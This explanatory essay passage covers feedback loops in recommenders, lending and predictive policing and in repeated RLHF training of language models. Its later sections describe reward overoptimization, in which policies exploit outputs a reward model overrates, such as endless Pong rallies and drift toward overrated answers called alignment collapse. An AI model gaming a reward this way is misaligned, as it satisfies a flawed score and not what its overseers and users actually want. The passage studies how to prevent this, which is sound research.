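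If the propensity is zero, there are no records to weight. In a purely greedy system, every propensity is 0 or 1, so every record has a weight of 1 and weighting leaves the data unchanged. In the film example, no weighting of film A's viewers could have corrected the estimate for film B.

The correction also has to use the probabilities with which officers actually visit each area. Suppose the software plans a 90 to 10 split between areas A and B, which have equal crime, but officers split their visits 60 to 40. Dividing by the planned probabilities turns 60 incidents from A into 67 and 40 from B into 400, so B appears to have six times as much crime. This problem is realistic, since the logs from Plainfield suggest that officers there ignored most of PredPol's predictions. It is easier to avoid in a recommender, because the software can log the probability of each recommendation as it makes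 it.

### Weighting a recommender that keeps retraining

In *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022) apply weighting to a recommender that retrains after every round. In their causal model, past ratings affect the next recommendation only through the system's current estimates of users' tastes. The platform knows those estimates and the rule that turns them into recommendations, so it can calculate the propensities without modelling how users behave. It then uses the propensities for weighting, to estimate how a user would rate an item if the choice of item had not depended on earlier data.

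Many platforms never recommend the same item to a user twice, so an item's propensity drops to zero once the user has seen it. Krauth and colleagues get around this by assuming that a user would respond to an item in the same way at any time. A rating from an earlier round can then stand in for the missing later ones. Suppose there are N possible pairs of a user and an item, and the platform shows one new pair per round. After t rounds, the weight for the pair it showed in round s with probability P is, apart from a constant factor:

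w = [ (t − s) + (N − t) / ((N − s + 1)P) ] / (N − s)

For example, a platform that picks one new pair per round has seen 50 of 100 possible pairs after 50 rounds. A random choice would have picked the pair from round 10 with probability 1/91. If the system was ten times as likely as that to pick it, the pair's weight is 0.5. If the system was a tenth as likely, the weight is 6. Plain inverse weights, measured against random choice, would be 0.1 and 10. The formula gives milder weights because the platform has already seen half of all pairs. Once it has seen all of them, no correction is needed and every weight is 1.

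Krauth and colleagues tested the method only in simulations. Its predictions were more accurate than those from ordinary retraining, although a model trained on randomly chosen items was usually better still. They also compared it with earlier corrections in a simulation with 3,000 users and 1,000 items. The average squared error was 2.00 with no correction, 1.90 with the best earlier method and 1.82 with theirs. This was a fairly easy test, because the recommender was only ten times as likely to show a top-100 item as any other unseen item. A real platform might never show most of its catalogue to a given user.

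The correction had mixed effects on homogenization. In an environment built from MovieLens ratings, it made users' recommendations less alike. In one built on the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, both the correction and learning from random items made recommendations more alike than ordinary retraining did. Feedback had apparently reduced homogenization there, so removing the effects of feedback increased homogenization. A platform that wants variety should therefore measure it directly rather than assume that a more accurate model will provide it.

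### How much to explore

Exploration gives neglected cases the non-zero propensity that weighting needs. The right amount depends on how long the service will use what it learns.

In the film example, B needs roughly ten more viewers to overcome its bad start. If the service offers the lower-ranked film to a share e of its viewers, this takes about 10/e viewers. Until then, it loses about a tenth of a finished film per viewer, or 1/e in total. After the switch to B, it loses 0.1e per viewer because it still offers A to a few people. Over N viewers, the expected loss is approximately:

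1/e + 0.1eN

If the service has 10,000 viewers and explores on either 1 or 10 per cent of them, it loses about 110 finished films. The best share for N viewers is √(10/N), which is about 3 per cent here and loses about 63 films. With a million viewers, the best share falls to 0.3 per cent. The service could do better by exploring less as the evidence accumulates, as Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds do.

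These methods can also explore too much. *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes how weak new items keep receiving traffic until the next update if a platform starts them with over-optimistic estimates and revises those estimates only in batches. Suppose users click on established items 5 per cent of the time, and the platform treats every click rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely for a new item. A click rate drawn at random for the new item will then exceed 5 per cent in 95 per cent of cases, so the platform will nearly always rank the new item above established ones until the update.

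### What platforms measured

Platforms have often struggled to justify exploration because ordinary trials tend to show no change or a drop in engagement, according to *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The Google researchers ran experiments on a short-video service with billions of users. One difficulty is that both groups in an ordinary trial draw on the same catalogue, so the control group also benefits when exploration discovers a good video.

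Su and colleagues therefore split the videos as well as the users, and each group of users saw only the videos assigned to it. In the treatment group, the service reserved some slots for new or little-watched videos. The researchers counted a video's positive interactions only after it had left the exploration programme, so the count excluded interactions from the extra exposure. Over three months, 48 per cent more videos passed 10,000 positive interactions in the treatment group than in the control group, and 54 per cent more passed ten million, which showed that the exploration slots had found future hits as well as niche videos.

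To link this to user satisfaction, the researchers hid random parts of the catalogue from another group for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. They plausibly infer that a larger catalogue of discovered videos would raise satisfaction. But hiding videos at random removes established favourites as well as obscure videos, so the experiment doesn't show how much users gain from newly discovered ones.

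In another experiment, which bears more directly on the feedback loop, Su and colleagues trained one model on data from exploring traffic and another on data from ordinary traffic, then tested each in the same non-exploring recommender. The model trained on exploration data was less uncertain and produced higher user satisfaction, and its advantage kept growing over three months. Only the training data differed, so this is good evidence that a recommender learns less from its own choices when it does not explore. The experiment does not show whether exploration benefits users overall, because the users who got the better model were not the ones who had received the exploratory recommendations.

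A six-week trial measured the effect of exploratory recommendations on the users who received them. The service used a version of Thompson sampling instead of reserved slots. Positive interactions with new videos rose by 1.2 to 2.6 per cent, and the number of satisfied daily users also rose. This more selective exploration seems to have done no net harm, even in the short term.

But splitting the catalogue can affect the results. In *The Price of Isolation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this at Snap by giving groups the same recommender but different shares of the catalogue. When they cut the creators available to a group from 70 to 10 per cent, viewing time on exploratory content fell by 12.3 per cent. The effect on the whole feed was about a tenth as large or less. Their model also implies that the problem can persist on a bigger platform if users' enjoyment depends on rare,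 exceptionally good matches, because a group with a small share of the catalogue still loses many of them. Google's comparison remains fair, because both groups had equally reduced catalogues, but the gain of about 50 per cent might not carry over to the full service.

Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PinEqualizer*, decided against splitting the catalogue at Pinterest, partly because it would have made users' recommendations worse. They withheld all new content from one group of users over a long period. The comparison group received new content, but the researchers removed an equal amount of content at random to keep both catalogues the same size. They report that long-term gains in retention outweighed the short-term losses from exploration. The number of successful sessions gained from new content was 24 per cent higher in 2025 than in 2024 in North America, and 49 per cent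 higher elsewhere.

Any platform would probably suffer without new content, so the Pinterest experiment measures the combined value of new items and the company's efforts to promote them. The results for individual components are more informative about exploration. On one part of the site, better information about items in the ranking model raised engagement with little-explored items by 18.5 per cent, and a dedicated pool of new items raised it by 16.9 per cent. An explicit bonus for rarely shown items added only 3.1 per cent, and a more refined bonus added another 5.3 per cent.

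One of Pinterest's ranking improvements was to hide some of an item's past clicks at random during training, which made the model rely more on the item's content. Pinterest could thus correct part of the bias against new items without showing users random items. But Gudmundsson and colleagues also found that reweighting is not enough if the system rarely shows new items. Similarly, in simulations by Jiang and colleagues, growing the pool of candidates slowed the drift in users' interests only when the recommender had some chance of showing the new items.

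### Random patrols

A police force could explore by sending some patrols to places chosen at random, but this would produce little data on areas as small as PredPol's boxes. Suppose a police division has 1,000 boxes and officers visit 20 a day, two of them at random. Each box then receives a random visit about once every 500 days. If officers find crime on 10 per cent of visits, random patrols will find an incident in a given box about once every 14 years. Random patrols are more useful for comparing larger areas. If the division has ten districts, each gets a random visit about once every five days.

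Randomness is also harder to justify ethically in policing than in film recommendation, because random patrols can expose people to stops, searches and arrests for minor offences without any local reason for police to be there. A defender could reply that residents of over-patrolled areas already bear this burden because of a flawed prediction, and that randomness spreads it more evenly. This reply is persuasive only if the force moves existing patrols instead of adding new ones, and if officers don't treat a random assignment as a reason to suspect anyone.

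Random patrols also take officers away from places where they might prevent crime. In the Pittsburgh trial, patrols of predicted hot spots reduced serious violence, so moving a tenth of them elsewhere could lead to more people getting hurt. The harm is smaller if the current predictions are poor, but the force may not know how good they are until it has tried random patrols.

Finally, a random visit mostly reveals offences that an officer can see from the street, and officers may be more vigilant in some neighbourhoods than in others. A force that can get the same information from residents' reports or surveys has good reason to prefer them, since they require no extra policing.

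### Randomly served traffic as a detector

A platform can also use randomization to test whether it has a feedback loop. Krauth and colleagues define the effect of feedback as the difference in performance between a recommender that learns from its own recommendations and an identical one that learns from items served at random. Researchers can run both in a simulation. A real platform can approximate the second by serving random items to a small share of its traffic and training a separate model on the responses.

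A simpler test compares the main model's predictions with outcomes in the random traffic. In the film example, the service predicts that 40 per cent of viewers will finish film B, but about 60 per cent of those who get it at random finish it. A hundred random viewings would be enough to detect an error of this size. Detecting an error of two percentage points would take about 2,400. Checking 10,000 films separately for an error that small would take about 24 million random viewings, so most platforms would have to test films in groups.

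A single comparison shows only that the model is biased. To detect a degenerate loop, the platform has to repeat the comparison after each retraining and check whether the error persists or grows, or whether coverage shrinks. It should also keep the random responses out of the training data. Training on them would help correct the model, but they could no longer serve as an independent check.

Lenders can do the same by approving a few applicants at random, as the lender in Kozodoi and colleagues' data did. Because defaults are costly, lenders will usually want to keep the sample and the loans small.

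### Measuring crime without the police

Reweighting can correct for where officers went, but not for crimes that victims never reported. Victim surveys can help with those because they also cover crimes the police don't know about.

The correction works like inverse-propensity weighting, with the probability of a report in place of the probability of a visit. In Bogotá, a hundred reports represent about 770 crimes in the district with the lowest reporting rate, 13 per cent, and about 300 in the district with the highest, 33 per cent. A model trained on the raw reports would treat two such districts as equal, although one had two and a half times as much crime as the other.

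Reporting rates have to be estimated, whereas a recommender can log its probabilities. Suppose a survey of 500 residents in a district finds 90 crime victims, 12 of whom went to the police. The estimated reporting rate is 13 per cent, but sampling error alone gives a plausible range of about 6 to 20 per cent. The correct multiplier for police reports could therefore be anywhere from about 5 to 17. A survey of this size can show that crime in a district is badly under-reported, but police can't use it to choose which street to patrol the next day.

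Victim surveys also miss offences without a direct victim, such as drug use. People may conceal crimes, particularly violence at home, from interviewers as well as from the police. But a survey does not depend on where the software sent officers, so its errors don't feed back into its results in the same way.

### Problems that reweighting leaves in place

The filter and the weights recover the rate at which officers discover incidents, which may differ from the crime rate. In the earlier case where officers miss 15 per cent of offences in A but none in B, the filter sends 48.3 per cent of patrols to A, although A has 52.4 per cent of the crime. The filter keeps patrols from increasingly concentrating in B but does not remove the bias that started the loop. Ensign and colleagues also warn that their solutions may stop working once reports and discoveries no longer follow true crime rates.

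Changed preferences need a different remedy, because the data about them may be accurate. If a recommender has shown someone so many cookery videos that they now love cookery, their clicks correctly describe their current taste. Weighting those clicks does not reveal what they would have liked otherwise. Krauth and colleagues assume that a user's response to an item stays the same over time, and suggest adding a model of changing preferences where it doesn't. Such a model can track the change, but the platform still has to decide whether it should have caused that change. If it shouldn't have, it has to change what it recommends, for example by repeating items less or by using the penalty that Carroll and colleagues tested.

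Accurate predictions don't guarantee creators fair exposure. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that users pay most attention to the top of a list, so a tiny difference in score can produce a large difference in views. A platform that wants to spread attention more evenly has to change how it ranks items, even if every score is correct.

They also warn that a one-off correction may fail because the loop keeps running. Suppose that, in the Oakland urn, the force corrects its 988 records once, so that the first area has exactly 56.7 per cent of them, and then goes back to counting raw discoveries. On the average path, the first area's share rises to about 66 per cent after 1,000 daily visits. So the force has to apply the filter or the weights every time it adds data.

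### The EU's rule on feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, will require developers to address feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into use. Developers must remove or minimize the risk that biased outputs from such a system shape its later inputs, and ensure that appropriate measures address any such loops.

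As of December 2026, this requirement does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, set new dates for the part of the Act that contains Article 15. For the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, the requirement now applies from 2 December 2027. According to the National Law Review, these uses include credit assessment and law enforcement, and the previous date was 2 August 2026. For AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, the requirement applies from 2 August 2028.

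Systems already in use before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. But providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A police force could therefore keep using an older high-risk system for several years without meeting the requirement.

It is doubtful whether software like PredPol counts as high-risk, because the Act's list of law enforcement uses mainly covers assessments of individual people and of evidence, and a map of risky places may fall outside it. The Act's high-risk uses do not include recommending films and music. Among the systems discussed here, a bank's credit model is the clearest case, provided that it continues to learn. Article 15(4) does not specify whether a model that the bank retrains every month and releases as a new version counts as continuing to learn. It also does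 not prescribe a test for feedback loops or a method of correcting them.

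## Assigning expert labels to the outputs of a model in training

Developers of language models often need experts to judge what a model writes. If a doctor takes twenty minutes to check one answer to a medical question, checking a thousand takes about 330 hours. The model can write a thousand answers in minutes, so doctors will see only a small share of its output.

The standard way to train on such judgements is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which uses two models. The *policy* is the language model in training. The *reward model* learns from the experts' judgements, or *labels*, to score any answer, including answers that no expert has read. When developers repeat the process, each round has four steps:

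1. The policy writes answers to a set of prompts.
2. Experts judge a few of the answers.
3. The developers train the reward model on these judgements.
4. They train the policy to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from a *reference policy*, usually an earlier version of the same model.

Experts then label answers from the new policy. They often compare two answers instead of approving or rejecting one, but the cycle is the same. This cycle meets the first two conditions for a degenerate loop, since the policy determines which answers experts see and developers use the experts' judgements in retraining. Whether it meets the other two depends on which labels the developers keep and whether they collect any for answers that did not come from the current policy.

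### Judgements instead of counts

In the urn model, extra patrols raise an area's recorded crime because the police force counts incidents. Experts who label a model's outputs instead judge each answer separately, so collecting more labels makes the estimated approval rate more precise without pushing it up. If doctors approve half of all answers of a certain kind, they will approve about half of them whether they read ten or a thousand.

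Labeling a model's outputs during training is closer to the case of the lender or the video service, which choose greedily and so correct their overestimates but not their underestimates. If the reward model scores a kind of answer too low, the policy produces fewer answers of that kind, and experts no longer get the examples whose labels could correct the score.

The urn model applies again if developers skip the reward model and train the policy to imitate every answer that experts approved. Each kind of answer's share of the training data is then proportional to how often the policy produced it, multiplied by its approval rate. Two equally good kinds would on average keep their initial split, like the two identical areas in Oakland.

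### A thousand labels a round

Suppose a medical chatbot usually offers a diagnosis straight away but asks a follow-up question first in 5 per cent of its answers. Doctors judge 1,000 randomly chosen answers per round, so follow-up questions get about 50 labels. For an approval rate near one half, the standard error with n labels is √(0.25/n), which is about 7 percentage points for 50 labels. If training cuts follow-up questions to 0.5 per cent of answers, they get about five labels and the standard error rises to 22 points. That is barely enough data to distinguish an approval rate of 30 per cent from one of 70 per cent.

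The developers could reserve 100 of the 1,000 labels and split them evenly between the two kinds of answer. Follow-up questions would get 50 of these and four or five of the other 900, about 54 in total, which would bring their standard error back to 0.07. Immediate diagnoses would lose 50 of their 995 labels, and their standard error would rise only from 0.0158 to 0.0163.

The shortage does lasting damage if the reward model has underrated the rare kind. Suppose doctors would approve 60 per cent of follow-up questions and 50 per cent of immediate diagnoses, but approve only 22 of the first 50 follow-up questions. (With 50 labels, the observed approval rate would be below one half about 6 per cent of the time.) In the known solution to the training in step 4, the odds of a follow-up question are the reference policy's odds multiplied by e^(d/τ), where d is the follow-up question's score minus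 the diagnosis's score and τ is the strength of the penalty. If the scores equal the observed approval rates, d is −0.06, and a τ of 0.0255 produces the fall from 5 to 0.5 per cent.

The table shows how many labels then go to follow-up questions on the average path. The developers train the reward model on all labels collected so far, and its score for immediate diagnoses is exactly right. In the last column, they reserve 100 labels from the second round onwards.

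| Round | Reference: original policy | Reference: latest policy | Reference: latest policy, with reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 54 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.8 | 61 |
| 4 | 19 | 0.2 | 128 |

If the original policy is the reference, follow-up questions become more common as soon as their score improves, and the fourth round's labels bring their approval rate above 50 per cent. If the latest policy is the reference, each round shrinks the already small share of follow-up questions, and the labels run out before they can correct the error. The reserve corrects the error with the second round's labels.

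The reserve works this well because the developers knew which two kinds of answer to separate. With a hundred kinds, 100 reserved labels would provide only one each, and a kind that nobody had thought of would get none. The example also scores each kind separately, whereas a real reward model uses labels on one kind of answer to score others, much as a lender uses one credit model for all applicants. Its score for follow-up questions could therefore be better or worse than their few labels suggest.

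### Why labels should mostly follow the policy

If experts spread their labels evenly over everything a policy could write, most of the labels would go to answers it will never produce. The reward model needs to be accurate about the answers the policy is becoming more likely to produce, because training reinforces whatever scores highest, including answers that score highly by mistake. Researchers call it *overoptimization* when the score keeps rising while the quality people perceive stalls or falls.

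*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) shows what can happen when no new labels are collected as the policy changes. The researchers trained systems to control simulated robots and play Atari games, using comparisons between clips one or two seconds long. People needed to judge less than 1 per cent of what the systems did. In one test, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, and the results were poor. In Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless repetitive rallies. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and the situations the system encountered changed as it learned. Human error cannot explain the failure, because the labels in this test came from the game's true score.

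Their main method also limited the risk of forgetting. The reward model trained on every comparison collected so far, and the researchers asked for labels less often as training went on, so comparisons of early behaviour remained a large share of the data.

Collecting labels repeatedly later became common for language models. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) cites Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemini as pipelines in which developers periodically retrain the reward model on preferences about the current policy's outputs. According to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), Anthropic researchers had done this in 2022 because their reward model had been trained on too few high-scoring answers to rate them reliably.

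Fixed data is sometimes enough to train a policy. Shin (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, chose comparisons from an existing data set and trained the policy without new interaction. On benchmarks selected as suitable for this approach, the policy could learn tasks that the data did not explicitly demonstrate.

### Two simulations of the whole loop

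Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran the full cycle for four rounds and found that errors shrank. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human judges. After one round, training the policy hard enough made its true score collapse. By the fourth round, the true score stayed positive when the policy was trained equally hard, if each round restarted from the original policy. The learned reward model also matched the simulated judge more closely, though the gains levelled off after about three rounds.

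As in the chatbot example, the choice of starting policy mattered. Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable option. When the researchers continued from the latest policy and used it as the reference, an overoptimized policy often failed to recover, and the average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round.

Training the reward model on labels from all rounds also worked better than training it on only the latest round's labels, but by the fourth round the full set was four times as large. A mixture of old and new labels no larger than one round's set did only slightly better than the latest labels alone. Most of the benefit therefore probably came from having more labels, and relatively little from covering older behaviour.

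Gauthier, Bach and Jordan found that the loop can also make a policy worse. In their main simulation, an "answer" is a point in a ten-dimensional space, and true quality peaks at one location. The policy moves towards higher scores predicted by a reward model, a small neural network that is retrained on the 50 most recent points. The policy first approaches the peak, then drifts away, which the researchers call *alignment collapse*. It moves into an area that the reward model overrates, and by the time new labels have corrected that error, it has moved to another overrated area.

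Keeping the last 500 data points did not help the policy reach the peak reliably, but keeping the full history brought it close. A larger network mostly eliminated the problem even with 50 points. Wolf and colleagues got their best results with a reward model that also kept every label, so the two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest.

The remedy that Gauthier, Bach and Jordan propose changes the score that the policy tries to maximise:

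r(y) − γ · (r(y) − U(y)) · ‖∇r(y)‖²

Here r(y) is the reward model's score for output y, U(y) is its true quality, and γ sets the strength of the correction. The last factor measures how much training on y would change y's own score. The correction lowers the scores of overrated outputs and raises those of underrated ones, but only for outputs that the policy still produces. True quality is unknown in practice, so the researchers also tested a version that estimates the error from the most recent change in the reward model's scores.

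They then tested both versions on a language model with a billion parameters. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, the version that used the simulated judge's preferences beat ordinary training in 63 per cent of comparisons, excluding ties. The version without those preferences won 55 per cent. These results are weak evidence that the loop harms language models. The simulated judge preferred answers that a frozen copy of the same model found probable, but the final test measured truthfulness. The test also covered only the finished models, so it does not show whether errors grew from round to round.

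These two studies come closest to testing the whole loop for RLHF, but both used simulated judges and models far smaller than those companies deploy. They show that policies can exploit overrated outputs and sometimes fail to recover. They measured overall quality rather than how many labels each kind of answer received, so the claim that a good but underrated kind of answer loses its labels and never returns still rests on an analogy with lending and recommendation.

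### Narrowing when every label is right

A policy can also narrow without any errors in the labels. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses repeated training on preferences that are known exactly. In its model, a number α describes how closely the reference follows the latest policy, from 0 (it stays with the original policy) to 1 (it is always the latest one).

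Suppose there are two possible answers and 60 per cent of annotators prefer the first. At a moderate strength of training, the logarithm of the first answer's odds changes as follows, where L is its current value:

L_next = αL + 0.1

If the policy starts with an even split, the first answer settles at 55 per cent of outputs when α is 0.5 and at 73 per cent when α is 0.9. When α is 1, its share keeps rising and reaches 99 per cent after 46 rounds. A 60 per cent majority then decides nearly every answer, although every label was correct. This may be harmless if the minority hardly cares, but it is a loss if 40 per cent of users need the other answer.

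Reserving labels for the second answer would not help, because the developers already know how people judge it. Chen and colleagues similarly conclude that mixing in answers from a fixed outside source cannot fundamentally prevent the concentration. Anchoring the policy more firmly to its original version limits the concentration, as the lower values of α show.

Preferences can also form a cycle. Annotators might prefer short answers to detailed ones, detailed answers to cautious ones, and cautious answers to short ones. The policy may then keep moving from one to the next. Chen and colleagues prove that in a symmetrical cycle of three answers, an even split is unstable if

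α² + a²β²λ²/3 > 1

where a is the margin by which the preferred answer beats one half, β is the strength of training, and λ is the share of labelled answers that come from the current policy. At α = 1, any cycle is enough if at least some labels come from the current policy.

The researchers also ran their equations on preference tables built from human ratings of four answers per prompt. Of these tables, 118 contained cycles and 4,924 had a consistent ranking. Stronger training or a reference closer to the latest policy generally increased the swings in the tables with cycles and the concentration in those with a consistent ranking. The researchers did not train a language model, so these results show how the equations behave with realistic preferences but don't measure how often developers encounter the problem.

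### Reusing old labels

New expert labels are expensive, so developers may prefer to adapt the ones they have. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, weight each old comparison by how much more likely the current policy is to produce the two answers than the original policy was:

w = π_new(a) π_new(b) / (π_old(a) π_old(b))

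Here π(a) is the probability that a policy gives answer a. With a language model, developers can calculate this probability directly instead of estimating it.

On a summarisation task with a billion-parameter model, the method's summaries beat the reference summaries 73.6 per cent of the time, compared with 62.9 per cent for standard training. The weighting can explain little of this gain, because the researchers raised the weights to the power 0.001 to keep them from varying wildly, which turns a ratio of a million into 1.014. They also changed the reference policy between stages. In a separate test, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6 to 67.5 per cent and the full method raised it to 71.7, so about two thirds of the gain in that test came without reweighting.

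Updating the reference policy helped in this experiment, whereas Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi got more reliable results by restarting from the original policy. A newer reference gives the policy more room to improve but makes any damage from earlier rounds harder to undo.

Weights that follow the policy also work against the correction for neglected cases. In the chatbot example, follow-up questions fell from 5 to 0.5 per cent of answers. For single answers, these weights would count each old label on a follow-up question as a tenth of a label, while weights designed to recover the original mixture of answers would count each new label on a follow-up question ten times. A developer has to decide whether the reward model should be accurate for the answers the policy writes now or for those it might write after better training. Police and lenders do not face this choice, because they want accurate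 estimates for a whole city or all applicants.

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) proposes a method that needs no new judgements. The reward model sorts the policy's latest answers into positive and negative examples, leaves out ambiguous ones, and trains on the rest. This keeps the training data close to the policy's current output, but it carries the same risk as reject inference in lending, since no expert has read the answers.

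### Choosing the most informative answers

Developers can also choose which of the policy's answers to label instead of drawing them at random. This method, called *active learning*, can require far fewer labels. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* gives the example of items on a line that are negative up to some cut-off and positive after it. Random sampling would need a million labels to find the cut-off, but repeatedly labeling the middle item of the remaining range would take only about 20.

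The same approach can make an error permanent. In another of Dasgupta's examples, the items form four groups along the line, with 45, 5, 5 and 45 per cent of the total. The first group is negative, the second positive, the third half negative and half positive, and the fourth positive. The learner starts with labels for a few random items. These may well all come from the two large groups, in which case it places its cut-off between them, in the third group. It then always requests a label for the item nearest to the cut-off, so every later label comes from the third group. Because it gets no labels from the second group, it keeps classifying that group as negative, and its error settles at 5 per cent even with unlimited labels. A cut-off before the second group would have an error of only 2.5 per cent.

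The learner got stuck because it measured its uncertainty from a single cut-off. Dasgupta describes methods that track every cut-off that is still plausible and request a label for any item that these cut-offs classify differently. After the first few labels, the plausible cut-offs include some on either side of the second group, so the learner requests labels from that group.

Another solution is to choose items at random, with higher probabilities for the more informative ones, and apply inverse-propensity weighting to the labels. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford do this in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*. They limit how much the weights can vary and prove bounds on the number of labels the learner needs.

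Removing the bias does not always improve a model. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) reports that the bias hurts simple models such as linear regression but can help neural networks by discouraging them from fitting their training data too closely. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) separates this statistical bias from overfitting, which makes a model look better on its training data than on new data. Overfitting remains even when the labels are perfectly weighted. Since reward models are usually large neural networks, a correction that is right in theory may not improve their scores.

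Tests on policies in training have been discouraging so far. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models' predictions disagreed most. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random and active selection in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters, using the same number of labels for both. Active selection produced no consistent gain. Its clearest benefit was with one fragile model, whose accuracy on general tests fell by an average of about 10 points under random selection but barely changed under active selection.

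In these experiments, both methods chose from the current policy's answers, so the comparison does not show whether developers should reserve labels for answers the policy has abandoned. The labels also came from AI judges, which made them cheap. Active selection made each training cycle about 20 times as long, which Oh and colleagues consider hard to justify. If every label took a doctor twenty minutes, needing even slightly fewer labels could justify the extra computation.

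Studies of how to divide a labelling budget mostly address other choices. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) examines how to split annotations between example answers for the policy to imitate and feedback for reinforcement learning. Many splits come within 2 to 10 per cent of the best result, and the range widens as models grow. The study covers a single sequence of the two stages and leaves alternating schedules to future work.

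*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) considers how to divide a computing budget between prompts and outputs. If every output takes the same amount of compute, then according to the paper's mathematical bound, it is better to generate one output for each of many prompts than several outputs for fewer prompts. Under a similar rule, experts would label answers to as many medical questions as possible, but the bound does not cover expert time. Neither study determines how many labels should go to the current policy's answers and how many to a reserve.

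### How far the precedent applies

Training moves a policy towards answers that the reward model overrates, because it rewards high scores whatever their cause, whereas burglars do not move to an area because police software overrates it. Developers therefore have a stronger reason to concentrate expert labels on the answers the policy is currently moving towards than police forces have to concentrate patrols where the forecast sends them.

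Developers also have better ways to prevent neglect. A developer can store and search every answer the policy writes, whether or not an expert judges it, whereas a police force knows nothing about unreported crime on a street that nobody patrols. If follow-up questions make up only 0.5 per cent of answers, the policy can write 10,000 answers and the developer can send the 50 or so follow-up questions to the doctors. The five labels in the earlier example came from choosing answers at random. This solution requires a way to find the neglected kind of answer without having experts read them all. Software can find answers that ask a question, but it may take a doctor to tell sound reasoning from a plausible mistake.

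Developers also know the probabilities behind their sample, whereas a police force may not know where its officers went. But these probabilities multiply over the length of an answer. If the new policy makes each of an answer's 200 word fragments 5 per cent more likely, the whole answer becomes about 17,000 times as likely. A few such answers could dominate the weighted data, which is why Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama flattened their weights so heavily.

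Finally, a developer who has saved an earlier version of the policy can bring back behaviour that training has removed. The original chatbot will still ask a follow-up question in 5 per cent of its answers, whereas nobody can return Oakland to an earlier year and patrol it differently. Doctors could judge those answers at any time, and the developer could check whether the reward model has underrated them. But the older version may ask worse questions than the current policy would with more training, so if doctors reject them, the developer still won't know whether the current policy could have learned to ask good ones.
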